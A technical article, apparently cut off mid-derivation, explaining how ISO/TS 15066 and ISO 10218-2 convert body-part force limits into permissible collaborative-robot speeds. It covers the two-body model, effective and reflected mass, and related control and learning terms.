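# How a collision model turns robot speed into contact force, and how controllers and learning systems use it

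## Why does a robot need to convert speed into force?

An industrial robot arm usually works behind a fence that keeps people out of its reach while it moves. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have also built lighter arms with rounded edges for open workplaces. Contact with a worker there may happen on purpose or by accident, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli note in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). Safety standards for these workplaces set a force limit for each part of the body, which is the highest contact force the robot may exert on it. In the mode of operation called power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person as long as force and pressure stay below the limits.

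A robot arm may place parts on a bench while a worker reaches in to straighten one. The force limit for contact with the worker's hand is 140 newtons if the contact lasts, about the weight of a 14-kilogram load, and 280 newtons if it is brief. Until the arm touches the hand, there is no contact force to control, so the controller can choose only the arm's posture and speed. The resulting force depends on those choices, but also on the hand's mass and the give of its tissue, which the controller cannot change. The standards therefore use a two-body model, in which the robot and the body part are masses joined by a linear spring that represents the tissue. Given a force limit, the model yields a maximum speed.

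A force sensor that stops the arm on contact is not enough to make fast motion safe. BGIA's *Design of workplaces with collaborative robots* (2009), a set of recommendations from the research institute of the German accident insurers, shows why by following a collision with an upper arm step by step. The sensor registers contact only when the force passes a threshold, and by then the tissue has already compressed slightly. Braking begins after that, and the robot keeps pressing further in until its speed reaches zero. This total travel has to fit within the deformation that the body part can take, which BGIA estimates by dividing the force limit by the stiffness, the force needed per millimetre of compression.

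For a hand, with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, that leaves less than 2 mm at the limit for lasting force and less than 4 mm at the limit for a knock. The current standard caps its "reduced speed" function at 250 mm per second, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions. At that speed an arm covers 4 mm in 16 milliseconds, and at one metre per second it takes 4 milliseconds. These figures assume that the hand stays put and the arm does not slow down; a hand that can move away has more margin. The speed at the moment of touch largely determines the first peak in force, but detection still ends the contact and keeps the lasting force down. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the accident insurers' umbrella body, concludes that a robot with force monitoring normally needs safe speed monitoring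 too, because its stop reaction takes time.

An installer could also measure the contact force instead of modeling it. DGUV's guide describes how to drive the robot into a force gauge with springs matched to the body part, and to lower the speed if the reading is too high. This suits an arm that repeats one programmed path, but DGUV lists a change of program among the events that can alter the contact loads. A controller that picks a new motion many times a second is in effect constantly changing its program, so it needs a limit it can compute.

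Speed and separation monitoring does not need to convert speed into force, because the robot must be able to stop before a person reaches it. The system therefore maintains the protective separation distance, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines as the shortest permissible distance between any hazardous moving part and any person. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) describes systems that use laser scanners or overhead cameras to slow or stop the robot when someone enters a zone. These systems need sensors and floor space, and a worker who often comes close will repeatedly interrupt the robot. Power and force limiting lets the arm keep working beside the worker, but at a lower speed.

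### Where the body limits come from

Each body part has both a force limit and a pressure limit, and an application that exceeds either one fails. The pressure limit is usually reached first when an edge or corner makes contact, and the force limit is usually reached first when the surface is broad or padded.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a square plunger, 14 mm on a side with rounded edges, into 29 points on the bodies of 100 adults. They raised the force by 2 to 5 newtons per second until the volunteer pushed a button to signal that the pressure had become painful. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* reports about 9,000 usable measurements. The pressure limits are the third quartile of the results. If that means the quartile across people, as seems likely, then three in four volunteers had already felt pain at or below the pressure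 the limit allows. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016), Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots called the specification's values conservative. That may be fair for injury, but it is hard to see how a third quartile is conservative for the onset of pain.

The force limits, which the two-body model takes as its input, have a different origin. Zanella and colleagues credit the Mainz study with both kinds of limit, but DGUV's guide attributes the force limits to a survey of 180 literature sources for thresholds below the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical ranking of injuries. The dates support DGUV's account. The Mainz study's final report was delivered in December 2014, while BGIA's recommendations, last revised in 2011, already gave limits of 65 newtons for the face, 140 for the chest, 160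 for the lower arm and 135 for the hand. BGIA called these orientation values that future research might adjust.

There was little research to adjust them with. KAN (2014), the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardization, had the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation search the German and English literature published since 1945. The institute evaluated 1,036 papers and found 37 relevant to the mechanical risks of collaborative robots.

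Slow-pressing tests also give no direct evidence of how much force a person can tolerate in an impact, so the standard uses a multiplier. Its transient limits, which apply to contact shorter than half a second, are twice its quasi-static limits, which apply to lasting contact. DGUV traces the factor of two to older publications on pain tolerance and crushing points, which reported factors of at least two and mostly more. BGIA's earlier limits were more cautious. Its impact limits were at most 50% higher than its clamping limits, and it allowed 180 newtons for an impact to the hand, compared with 280 under the present rule. The permissible speed rises in proportion to the force limit, so the choice of factor lets the robot move more than 50% faster. No multiplier applies to the skull, forehead or face, and DGUV tells installers to lay out the system so that the robot cannot touch the head.

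ISO defines the two types of contact by clamping rather than duration. Contact is quasi-static if the robot can trap the body part and transient if the body part can recoil. Classifying by duration usually gives the same result, but a trapped hand also receives a sharp initial peak of force. DGUV applies the transient limit to that peak and the quasi-static limit to the force that remains. It is clearer to choose the limit by duration and to describe the contact as free, when the body part can move away, or constrained, when something such as the bench holds it in place.

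Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce the specification's figures for twelve body regions. Four of them, with the transient limits that follow from DGUV's multipliers, are these:

| Body part | Quasi-static force limit (N) | Transient force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | no multiplier | 75 | 4.4 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 |
| Lower arm | 160 | 320 | 40 | 2 |
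| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 |

A force limit alone does not determine how fast a robot may move, because the contact force at a given speed depends on the stiffness and effective mass of the body part it hits. The effective mass is the mass that the model assigns to that part. The chest and hand have the same force limit, but the chest is a third as stiff as the hand and has an effective mass of 40 kg, while the hand is so light that a blow can push it aside.

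### From specification to standard

ISO first published the limits and the model in February 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, which ranks below a full standard. Nelson Shea described it as voluntary, expected to become a standard, and "not quite ready for primetime". ISO wrote in the introduction that it expected the values for power and force limiting to evolve.

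In February 2025, ISO published a second edition of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot applications, which incorporates the content of the specification. Zanella and colleagues report that Annex M of the new edition keeps the limits and methods for power and force limiting unchanged, so the two documents are interchangeable for those limits and methods.

The language around the limits did change. The specification had listed four modes of collaborative operation: monitored stop, hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* (2023) explains that the drafters removed the monitored stop from the list because many ordinary robots need it too, and that they deleted the term "collaborative operation". In their view, only an application can be collaborative, not the robot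 itself. Nelson Shea had made the same point using the example of a gentle arm that handles a knife.

Both documents are current as of December 2026. ISO's catalogue lists the specification as confirmed in 2022 and due for revision (ISO, 2016), and the new standard as published (ISO, 2025). Work on a successor to the specification, ISO/AWI 15066-1, began in June 2025. Its subject is biomechanical thresholds and data, according to DIN's project listing, *Collaborative Safety*. The IFA (formerly BGIA) and the Fraunhofer institute have determined force and pressure limits for impacts by experiment and submitted them to the committees, so the figures in the table may change.

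The European Union's Official Journal listed the new standard under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who follows the standard can now presume conformity with the directive's requirements that it covers. The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. NSAI, the Irish standards body, expects in its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) that every harmonised standard will need at least a new annex that ties it to the regulation.

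The limits are widely used, but ISO 10218-2 excludes household products, medical uses and service robots that the public can access. Designers of such robots can borrow the limits, and the 2016 specification encourages them to look at its principles, but neither document applies to their machines.

### The objection to tolerated contact

Some safety specialists reject the premise that it is acceptable for a robot to hit someone gently. Three of them, from the French occupational safety institute INRS, argued against it in KAN's *How can European standards address physical contact between robots and human beings?* (2015), while ISO was still drafting the specification. Under the Machinery Directive, anything that could injure people or harm their health counts as a hazard, and the three authors take health to include mental effects. European design principles require machinery to fit the people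 who work with it, and the specialists argue that these principles no longer accept a limit on contact force as a protective measure, except for the residual risks of powered guards. Such a limit also does nothing about the strain of dodging a robot or of repeated contact, which some people cope with better than others. They call tolerable involuntary contact "untenable". In their view, power and force limiting could at most supplement a mode that prevents contact, to cover a risk that seldom arises.

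ISO reasons that if safety means keeping operators out, many tasks that need a human hand cannot use a robot at all. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* argues that nobody can rule out a collision once people share the robot's space, so the strain from a collision must stay low and tolerable. KAN had accepted this premise a year before it printed the INRS article. Its complaint was that standards should define classes of injury by the measured load on the body, not by the pain that follows.

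The two camps are closer than the word "untenable" suggests. DGUV also wants contact kept to a minimum, and BGIA classed collisions as undesired events. They disagree on whether a force limit may be used without a fence or another mode as backup, which DGUV and ISO permit but INRS would not. The INRS specialists also have a point about mental strain, which a limit in newtons does not resolve. The Mainz volunteers expected the plunger and held the button, so their situation differed from that of a worker whom an arm bumps several times a shift. DGUV leaves this to the employer's risk assessment, and its guide lists psychological hazard among the things to check.

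### Terms from control and learning

A speed limit is useful only if the software that moves the arm enforces it. One way to do this is with model-predictive control. Many times a second, the controller uses a model of the arm to predict where different sequences of commands would take it over the next moment. It chooses the sequence that best serves the task without violating any constraint, carries out the first command, and repeats the process from the arm's new position. One of the constraints can be a speed limit near the worker's hand.

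Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives a reward (a number that measures how well it is doing its task), and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action. If the reward counts only parts placed per minute, the policy will tend towards fast motion even when a person's hands are nearby. Researchers can therefore add a cost, a second number that training keeps low or below a set limit, and make it rise whenever the arm exceeds the permissible speed near a person. In reinforcement learning with a separate reward, "cost" covers only the behaviour to be avoided, whereas control engineers often use the word for everything a model-predictive controller minimises, including terms for the task itself.

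A policy with a low average safety penalty can still break the limit on a particular reach. A safety filter guards against this. It sits between the policy, or any other controller, and the motors, and changes a commanded motion only when that motion would break a safety constraint. If the permissible speed towards a hand is 0.5 metres per second, the filter cuts a command of 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves a command of 0.4 unchanged.

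## How does the model turn a force limit into a maximum speed?

The two-body model calculates the permissible speed from the force limit F_max, the stiffness k of the body part, the human effective mass m_H and the robot effective mass m_R. The first three come from the standard's tables. m_R depends on the arm, its load and its posture, but a fixed value is enough to show how the model works.

### From momentum to a speed limit

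In the model, the robot is a block of mass m_R sliding at speed v towards the body part, a second block of mass m_H at rest behind its spring. When the robot touches the spring, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The spring shortens until their speeds are equal, which is when the compression and the force are greatest.

The common speed v_c follows from conservation of momentum. The model assumes that no outside force acts during the compression, which means that the motors neither push nor brake. The robot's momentum before contact then equals the momentum of both masses moving together:

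m_R v = (m_R + m_H) v_c, so v_c = m_R v / (m_R + m_H)

Zanella and colleagues simulate a 3 kg robot mass hitting a 1 kg body mass at 1 metre per second. The two reach a common speed of about 0.75 metres per second, as the formula predicts.

The next step compares energies. The robot starts with kinetic energy ½m_R v². At greatest compression the two masses together have ½(m_R + m_H)v_c², which is less. The spring holds the difference:

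½m_R v² − ½(m_R + m_H)v_c² = ½ · [m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)] · v² = ½μv²

The expression in square brackets is the reduced mass μ, and ½μv² is the transferred energy. In the simulated case, μ is 0.75 kg. The spring absorbs 0.375 of the robot's 1.5 joules, and the other 1.125 remain as kinetic energy of the two masses.

A linear spring compressed by a distance x pushes back with force F = kx and stores energy ½kx², which equals F²/2k. Setting this equal to the transferred energy gives the peak force, and putting the force limit in place of F gives the permissible speed:

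F²/2k = ½μv², so F = v√(μk) and v_max = F_max / √(μk)

*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) quotes the specification's equation A.6 as v ≤ (F_max/√k) · √(1/m_R + 1/m_H). The right-hand side equals F_max/√(μk), because 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H. Substituting the greatest energy the tissue may store, U_max = F_max²/(2k), gives v_max = √(2U_max/μ). Zanella and colleagues print this last version with U_max outside the square root and without the factor of two, so their result does not have the units of a speed, although the steps before it are correct.

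The maximum speed is proportional to the force limit and inversely proportional to the square root of both stiffness and mass. Doubling the force limit therefore doubles the maximum speed, while making the tissue four times as stiff halves it.

If pressure is the tighter limit, the same formula applies with F_max = p_max · A, where p_max is the pressure limit and A the contact area. Suppose a body part tolerates 200 newtons per square centimetre and the edge of a gripper touches it over half a square centimetre. The force may then reach only 100 newtons, even if the force limit is higher. Zanella and colleagues point out that the maximum speed rises in proportion to the area, and they recommend adjusting F_max whenever a designer knows the real area. If the force limit is 280 newtons, however, it becomes the tighter limit above 1.4 square centimetres in this example, and increasing the area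 further does not raise the maximum speed. The formula also treats the pressure as even across the contact, which it rarely is at an edge.

### A free hand and a chest

Zanella and colleagues use the Franka Emika Panda, a light seven-jointed arm, as their example. Without a gripper or load, its effective mass is 5.545 kg under the standard's half-mass rule. If the arm hits a hand or a chest that is free to move away, the transient force limit is 280 newtons in either case.

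For the hand, with an effective mass of 0.6 kg, the reduced mass is 5.545 × 0.6 / 6.145 = 0.541 kg. The stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre, or 75,000 newtons per metre, so √(μk) is about 202. Each metre per second of approach speed therefore produces about 202 newtons of peak force, and a limit of 280 newtons gives a maximum speed of 1.39 metres per second. For the chest, with an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, the same calculation gives 0.80 metres per second.

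| | Free hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced mass (kg) | 0.54 | 4.87 |
| Peak force per metre per second of speed (N) | 202 | 349 |
| Permissible speed (m/s) | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Robot's kinetic energy at that speed (J) | 5.35 | 1.79 |
| Transferred energy (J) | 0.52 | 1.57 |
| Greatest compression (mm) | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Time from touch to greatest compression (ms) | 4.2 | 22 |

The hand allows more speed than the chest, even though it is three times as stiff, because the reduced mass for the hand is only a ninth of that for the chest. The higher stiffness alone would lower the permissible speed by a factor of √3, from 0.80 to 0.46 metres per second, but the smaller reduced mass raises it by a factor of three. In terms of energy, the tissue of the hand can store only a third as much as the chest before the force reaches 280 newtons. However, the hand moves off with the robot and takes up only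 10% of the robot's kinetic energy, while the heavy chest hardly moves and takes up 88%.

The hand allows a higher speed than the chest only if the robot's effective mass is above about 1.3 kg. With a lighter robot, the chest would allow the higher speed, because its lower stiffness would matter more than the hand's lower mass.

The model assumes that the motors do nothing during the impact. Whether this is reasonable depends on the time to greatest compression, shown in the last row of the table. This time is (π/2)√(μ/k), which does not depend on speed, so a faster impact produces a higher peak force but does not reach it sooner. Four milliseconds is too short for detection and braking to make much difference. For the chest, the time is twenty-two milliseconds, or about twenty cycles of a controller that runs a thousand times a second, so the assumption is weaker. The motors could lower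 the peak force by braking, or raise it by trying to hold the planned speed.

The limit covers only the compression of the tissue. At greatest compression the hand is moving at 1.25 metres per second, and if the tissue returned all its stored energy, the hand would leave the robot at twice that speed. Zanella and colleagues warn that the energy left in a heavy robot can cause such secondary motion. A hand knocked into the edge of a bench could be hit harder there than by the robot, and v_max does not account for this second impact.

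The paper's table of speeds implies higher values for this arm with the same mass estimate, of about 1.99 metres per second for the hand and 0.88 for the chest. In the two-body model, those speeds would produce forces of about 400 and 310 newtons. The table's values for the arms, back and abdomen agree with the doubled force limits, so the hand and chest speeds were probably calculated from different inputs. A designer who works from the 280-newton limit should use 1.39 metres per second for the hand and 0.80 for the chest.

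### How much the masses matter

Effective masses are hard to know exactly, so it helps to know how far an error in them carries through to the speed. Taking logarithms of the formula turns the question into one about percentages:

ln v_max = ln F_max − ½ ln k + ½ ln(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Differentiating the logarithm of the permissible speed with respect to ln m_R gives −½ · m_H / (m_R + m_H), which is approximately the percentage change in permissible speed for each 1% increase in the robot's effective mass. The fraction m_H / (m_R + m_H) is also the share of the robot's kinetic energy that goes into the tissue, which was 10% for the hand and 88% for the chest, so the sensitivities are about −0.05 and −0.44. If the robot is 10% heavier than the designer thought, the correct speed is about 0.5% lower for the hand and 4% lower for the chest. If it is twice as heavy, the limit falls from 1.39 to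 1.36 metres per second for the hand and from 0.80 to 0.60 for the chest.

Commercial robots show the same pattern. In *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) applied the formula to four of them, with effective masses of 5.54 to 11.35 kg under the half-mass rule. From the lightest to the heaviest, the reduced mass for a free hand rose only from 0.54 to 0.57 kg, and the permissible speed fell from 1.29 to 1.25 metres per second. Both speeds are about 0.1 metres per second lower than the formula gives with the paper's inputs, but the formula does predict the small difference between them. Finding the robot's effective mass more accurately will therefore change the permissible speed little for the hand but a good deal for the trunk.

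As the robot's mass grows without limit, the reduced mass approaches m_H and the permissible speed approaches F_max / √(k m_H). This speed is 1.32 metres per second for the hand and 0.28 for the chest. Under the model, a robot of any mass could therefore hit a free hand at 1.32 metres per second without exceeding the force limit, as long as the hand didn't then meet something solid.

The maximum speed for the hand depends instead on the 0.6 kg that the standard assigns to it. The sensitivity of the maximum speed to the human effective mass is −½ · m_R / (m_R + m_H), or −0.45 for the hand and −0.06 for the chest. The human effective mass is partly a matter of judgement. Zanella and colleagues explain that the standard's masses differ from anatomical masses. A man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the standard assigns it 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder recoils with it. A thigh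 weighs about 9.8 kg, but the standard assigns it 75 kg, the weight of a whole person, because a standing person cannot pull a thigh away.

How much of the arm moves with a struck hand presumably depends on how the person holds it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) lists effective masses of 0.6 kg for the hand, 2.6 kg for the forearm and 5.6 kg for the entire arm, which look like running totals of the standard's figures. If a worker's arm is rigid behind the hand, so that all 5.6 kg must move, the permissible speed at the hand drops from 1.39 to 0.61 metres per second, and improving the model of the robot would not reveal this drop.

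When only one of the two masses is well known, a rough check is still possible. The reduced mass is always less than the lighter mass and at least half of it. Using the lighter mass alone therefore gives a conservative speed, and the full formula gives a speed at most √2 times as high. The lighter-mass speed is thus a lower bound, although Zanella and colleagues print it as an upper bound. For the hand, it is 1.32 metres per second, compared with 1.39 from the full formula.

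### The dispute over the "fully inelastic" collision

In a fully inelastic collision, the two bodies lose kinetic energy and do not separate after impact. The standard's formula is derived by assuming such a collision, with the tissue absorbing all the lost energy. Researchers disagree about whether this assumption makes the speed limit too strict.

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) call the assumption of fully inelastic contact "highly conservative" in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*. They argue that real contact usually lies between fully elastic and fully inelastic, so a speed computed for the inelastic extreme will usually be inaccurate or lower than necessary. In *Humanoid robots*, a lecture course at the Czech Technical University in Prague, Hoffmann (2024) also describes the assumption as a worst case, in which all the energy goes into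 the body region the robot strikes.

Zanella and colleagues reply that the assumption is unnecessary. The force peaks at greatest compression, before any rebound begins, so the peak doesn't depend on whether the tissue later returns the energy or turns it into heat. The derivation from momentum and energy uses nothing that happens after the peak, yet it gives the same formula, because two bodies at greatest compression share one velocity, as they do at the end of a fully inelastic collision. In both cases, their total kinetic energy has fallen by ½μv².

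Zanella and colleagues are right about rebound. A bouncier collision with the same masses, spring and approach speed has the same peak force, so accounting for rebound would not let a controller allow a higher speed. If anything, the word "inelastic" is misleading, because the model treats the tissue as a perfect spring until the force peaks.

The complaint still has some merit when applied to losses during compression. Tissue resists being squeezed quickly as well as deeply, and some energy turns to heat as it compresses. If a simple damper is added beside the spring, moderate damping lowers the peak total force to about 81% of v√(μk), which would allow roughly a fifth more speed. Heavy damping makes the force jump at first touch and exceed the model's value. Losses can therefore make the formula too strict or too lenient, and knowing that a collision is partly inelastic is not enough to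 tell which.

Hoffmann's worst case also holds, independently of rebound, because the model treats the robot as rigid and puts all the deformation into the person. A padded cover or a flexible joint would absorb some of the energy and lower the peak force. If a cover were as soft as the tissue under it, the combined stiffness would halve and the permissible speed would rise by about 40%.

Benzi and colleagues propose limiting the robot's energy instead of its speed. For a free body part, this can be stricter than the speed rule they want to replace. Their controller keeps the robot's kinetic energy below the energy that the tissue may store. Zanella and colleagues note that this is equivalent to giving the body part infinite mass, as if something held it in place. In the hand example, the robot may carry 5.35 joules because only 0.52 joules reach the tissue. Capping its kinetic energy at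 0.52 joules would limit the same 5.545 kg to 0.43 metres per second instead of 1.39. For the chest, which absorbs most of the energy, the cap would lower the speed only from 0.80 to 0.75 metres per second.

### A person's own motion counts

The derivation started with the body part at rest. When the body part is moving, v in the formula is its speed relative to the robot at the moment of touch, because the tissue compresses according to how fast the two surfaces approach each other. If the robot and the hand move in the same direction at the same speed, there is no impact. Benzi and colleagues measure v along the shortest line between the body part and the nearest link of the robot. The model excludes motion across that line, which slides the surfaces past each other.

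When a worker reaches towards the arm, the robot's permissible speed falls. If the limit is 1.39 metres per second and the hand approaches at 0.5, the robot can move at up to 0.89. Thumm and colleagues assume that no body part approaches a robot faster than 1.6 metres per second, a figure from a standard on the placing of safeguards. The model predicts a peak force of about 322 newtons on a hand that strikes the stationary 5.545 kg arm at that speed. To keep the force under 280 newtons, the arm would have to back away at about 0.2 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues similarly ask what a robot could do to remain safe if a person runs into it while it is stationary.

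Researchers usually avoid the problem by making an assumption about how people move. Svarny and colleagues treat the hand as still, which is reasonable because their robot arm descends on a hand resting on a table. Thumm and colleagues assume that nobody actively moves into a harmful contact, so the relative speed never exceeds the robot's own. They use the 1.6 metres per second to calculate where a person could be within the next moment, but not how hard the contact would be.

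That assumption assigns responsibility for a collision, and a robot probably couldn't be useful without some version of it. But it does not lower the force. A worker who reaches quickly for a part without looking may hit the arm by accident, and the force still depends on the combined speed of the hand and the arm. A designer who expects such reaches could subtract a typical hand speed from v_max and limit the robot to the remainder. If the system tracks the person, it can subtract the measured speed instead.

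### Checking the standard's energy limits

The new edition of ISO 10218-2 also lists limits as energies, so a designer doesn't have to convert them from forces. Thumm and colleagues use five of these energy limits, taken from the 2024 final draft. Each should equal F_max²/(2k), so a reader can check them against the force limits (F_max) and stiffnesses (k) that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce.

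| Body part | Listed energy (J) | Transient force limit (N) | F_max²/2k (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 280 | 0.52 |
| Lower arm | 1.3 | 320 | 1.28 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 300 | 1.50 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 280 | 1.57 |
| Face | 0.11 | 65 | 0.028 |

The figures for the arms and chest agree to within rounding. The hand's figure is slightly low, corresponding to 271 newtons, which errs on the safe side. The face's figure of 0.11 joules is four times too high and corresponds to a force of about 130 newtons, twice the limit of 65. Someone seems to have applied the transient multiplier of two to every body part when calculating the energies, although the face has no multiplier.

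Because energy grows with the square of speed, an energy value that is four times too high doubles the permissible speed. With an effective mass of 4.4 kg for the head and 5.545 kg for the robot, the maximum speed is 0.15 metres per second when calculated from the 65-newton limit and 0.30 when calculated from the listed energy. Zanella and colleagues also arrive at 0.15.

Thumm and colleagues describe the listed values for the head as conservative. Their method removes part of the error because it compares the listed value with all of the robot's kinetic energy, not only the part that reaches the tissue. Under this method, a 5.545 kg robot could move at 0.20 metres per second. At that speed, the model still predicts about 85 newtons on a face that is free to move, which is above the limit. A controller that works with energies should therefore use 0.028 joules for the face.

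## How heavy is the robot at the point of contact?

The calculations so far gave the Panda an effective mass of 5.545 kg, regardless of which part of the arm struck the person or which way it was moving. They used the half-mass rule, m_R = M/2 + m_L, where M is the mass of all the moving parts and m_L is the payload (the gripper and whatever it holds). The rule needs only these two masses, but an arm's resistance to a push also depends on where it is pushed, just as a door is harder to move near the hinge than at the handle.

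Researchers can disagree even about the two weights. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) lists the UR10e, a six-jointed arm from Universal Robots, at 33.5 kg in total. Svarny and colleagues count about 30 kg of that as moving, which gives an effective mass of 15 kg without a payload. In their 2022 comparison of four robots, Kirschner and colleagues used an effective mass of 10.87 kg for the same model, based on the manufacturer's joint masses. The higher figure probably includes the housing of the first joint, which only turns on the spot. For a free chest, 15 kg gives a permissible speed of 0.54 metres per second and 10.87 kg gives 0.61. Kirschner and colleagues found reliable joint masses only for the UR10e, so for many arms M is an estimate.

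### A rod that turns about one end

The simplest robot arm is a uniform rod of mass M and length L that turns about a pivot at one end. Its moment of inertia I, which measures how strongly it resists a change in rotation, is ML²/3. Suppose a force F pushes the rod sideways at a distance r from the pivot. The torque is Fr, so the rod's angular acceleration is Fr/I and the pushed point accelerates at Fr²/I. Sharkawy (2021), in *An Investigation on the Effective Mass of the Robot*, defines effective mass as the inverse of the acceleration that a unit force produces. For the rod this gives:

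m_R = I/r² = ML²/(3r²)

For a sideways push, the rod's effective mass is M/3 at the tip and 4M/3 at the middle. A push along the rod towards the pivot does not move it, so the effective mass in that direction is infinite. The half-mass rule gives M/2 in all three cases. It is correct only for a sideways push about 82% of the way from the pivot to the tip. The rule overestimates the mass beyond that point and underestimates it nearer the pivot.

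A 6 kg rod one metre long turns at one radian per second. Its middle is effectively four times as heavy as its tip but moves at half the speed, so the two points carry the same energy. The forces come from the two-body model.

| | Tip | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass (kg) | 2 | 8 |
| Speed (m/s) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Kinetic energy, ½m_R v² (J) | 1 | 1 |
| Peak force on a free hand (N) | 186 | 102 |
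| Peak force on a free chest (N) | 218 | 204 |

At a given rotation speed, the predicted force is always greatest at the tip. The difference between the tip and other points is much larger for the hand, because the hand can recoil.

Whether the half-mass rule is safe here depends on which point of the rod must obey the speed limit. The rule gives this rod a mass of 3 kg, which allows it to move towards a chest at up to 1.06 metres per second. If the tip keeps to that speed, the model predicts a force of 231 newtons at the tip and 216 at the middle, both below the force limit of 280. But Benzi and colleagues apply the speed limit to the link closest to the person. If the chest is beside the middle of the rod and the middle moves at 1.06 metres per second, the predicted force is 433 newtons, which exceeds the force limit.

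A payload at the tip adds m_L L² to the moment of inertia. The effective mass is then M/3 + m_L at the tip and 4M/3 + 4m_L at the middle. With M = 6 kg and a 2 kg payload, that is 4 kg at the tip and 16 kg at the middle, while the half-mass rule gives 5 kg. The rule adds the payload's mass once, which is correct at the tip, but at the middle the payload contributes four times its mass.

Laboratories use the same relation to build stand-ins for robots. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026), a study of injury thresholds for the hand and fingers, uses a weighted pendulum in place of a robot. The researchers calculate the pendulum's effective mass from its moment of inertia and the distance between the pivot and the point of collision, and change it by adding up to 8 kg of weights.

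### Khatib's reflected mass

An arm with several joints can give way at all of them at once. Oussama Khatib, a roboticist at Stanford, extended the rod calculation to this case. His formula gives the reflected mass, which is the robot effective mass for one contact point, one posture and one direction:

m_u = (uᵀ J M(q)⁻¹ Jᵀ u)⁻¹

The symbols have these meanings:

- q is the list of joint angles, which describes the arm's posture.
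- u is a vector of length one that points in the direction of impact.
- J is the translational Jacobian at the contact point. It is a matrix with three rows and one column per joint, and it converts joint speeds into the velocity of that point. Its transpose, Jᵀ, converts a force at the point into torques at the joints.
- M(q) is the joint-space inertia matrix, not the total mass M of the half-mass rule. It gives the torques needed for a given set of joint accelerations, so its inverse converts torques into accelerations.

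The expression in brackets is easiest to read from right to left. A push of one newton along u produces the torques Jᵀu. M(q)⁻¹ turns these into joint accelerations, J turns those into the acceleration of the contact point, and uᵀ keeps the part along u. The result is acceleration per newton, and its inverse is a mass. For a sideways push on the rod, J is r and M(q) is I, so the formula gives I/r² again.

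A full Jacobian has three more rows, which describe how the struck link rotates. The formula leaves them out because a push at a single point applies no separate torque there. If a programmer instead inverts the full six-by-six matrix first and then reads off the mass along u, they get the mass of an arm whose struck link cannot rotate or move sideways. That mass is at least as large as the reflected mass and often much larger.

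*Inertial Properties*, a set of slides on Khatib's Stanford website, uses an arm with two links of equal length as an example. All its mass sits at two points, m₁ at the elbow and m₂ at the tip, and q₂ is the angle by which the elbow bends away from straight. A push on the tip at right angles to the forearm swings the forearm about the elbow, so only m₂ resists it. A push along the forearm reaches the elbow, which can move only at right angles to the upper arm. The reflected masses in these two directions are:

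across the forearm: m₂

along the forearm: m₂ + m₁/sin²q₂

With 4 kg at the elbow and 1 kg at the tip, the half-mass rule gives 2.5 kg in every pose. With the elbow at a right angle, the reflected mass is 1 kg across the forearm and 5 kg along it. If the elbow opens until it is 30 degrees from straight, the mass along the forearm rises to 17 kg, and in a fully straight arm it is unbounded. The permissible speed stays above zero even then, because the reduced mass can never exceed the mass of the body part. Zanella and colleagues note that the half-mass rule makes the robot needlessly slow where its estimate exceeds the reflected mass, and allows an unsafe speed where its estimate is too low.

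No simple rule relates the mass to the position of the hand. Sharkawy calculated the mass for downward impacts with two- and three-link arms with dimensions from a KUKA robot. As the hand moved up or outwards, the mass sometimes rose and sometimes fell, depending on the joint angles. Svarny and colleagues approximated the UR10e by three links of 13, 4 and 4 kg and kept the elbow up. In that case, the calculated mass followed the same pattern as the forces they measured, which generally fell as the hand moved farther from the base or higher above it.

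### When the direction of impact is unknown

The formula needs a contact point and a direction, and a controller often knows neither in advance. For example, a worker who leans in may meet the elbow instead of the gripper. The controller can assume that contact happens in the heaviest direction. The reflected masses in the lightest and heaviest directions are 1/λ_max and 1/λ_min, where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix J M(q)⁻¹ Jᵀ. (Sharkawy prints them with square roots over the eigenvalues, which gives the axis lengths of the ellipsoid he uses to picture the masses. The masses are the squares of those lengths.) Assuming the heaviest direction works for a bent arm. But a nearly straight arm can hardly move in its heaviest direction, so the assumption combines a huge mass with a speed the arm could not reach in that direction.

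The robot's total kinetic energy gives a more useful bound. It is K = ½q̇ᵀM(q)q̇, where q̇ is the list of joint speeds. The contact point approaches the person at v_u = uᵀJq̇, and many combinations of joint speeds produce the same v_u. To find the one with the least energy, minimise K while holding v_u fixed. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that enforces the fixed speed, the condition is:

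M(q)q̇ = λJᵀu, so q̇ = λM(q)⁻¹Jᵀu

Putting these joint speeds into the expression for v_u gives v_u = λ/m_u, so λ = m_u v_u. Putting them into K gives:

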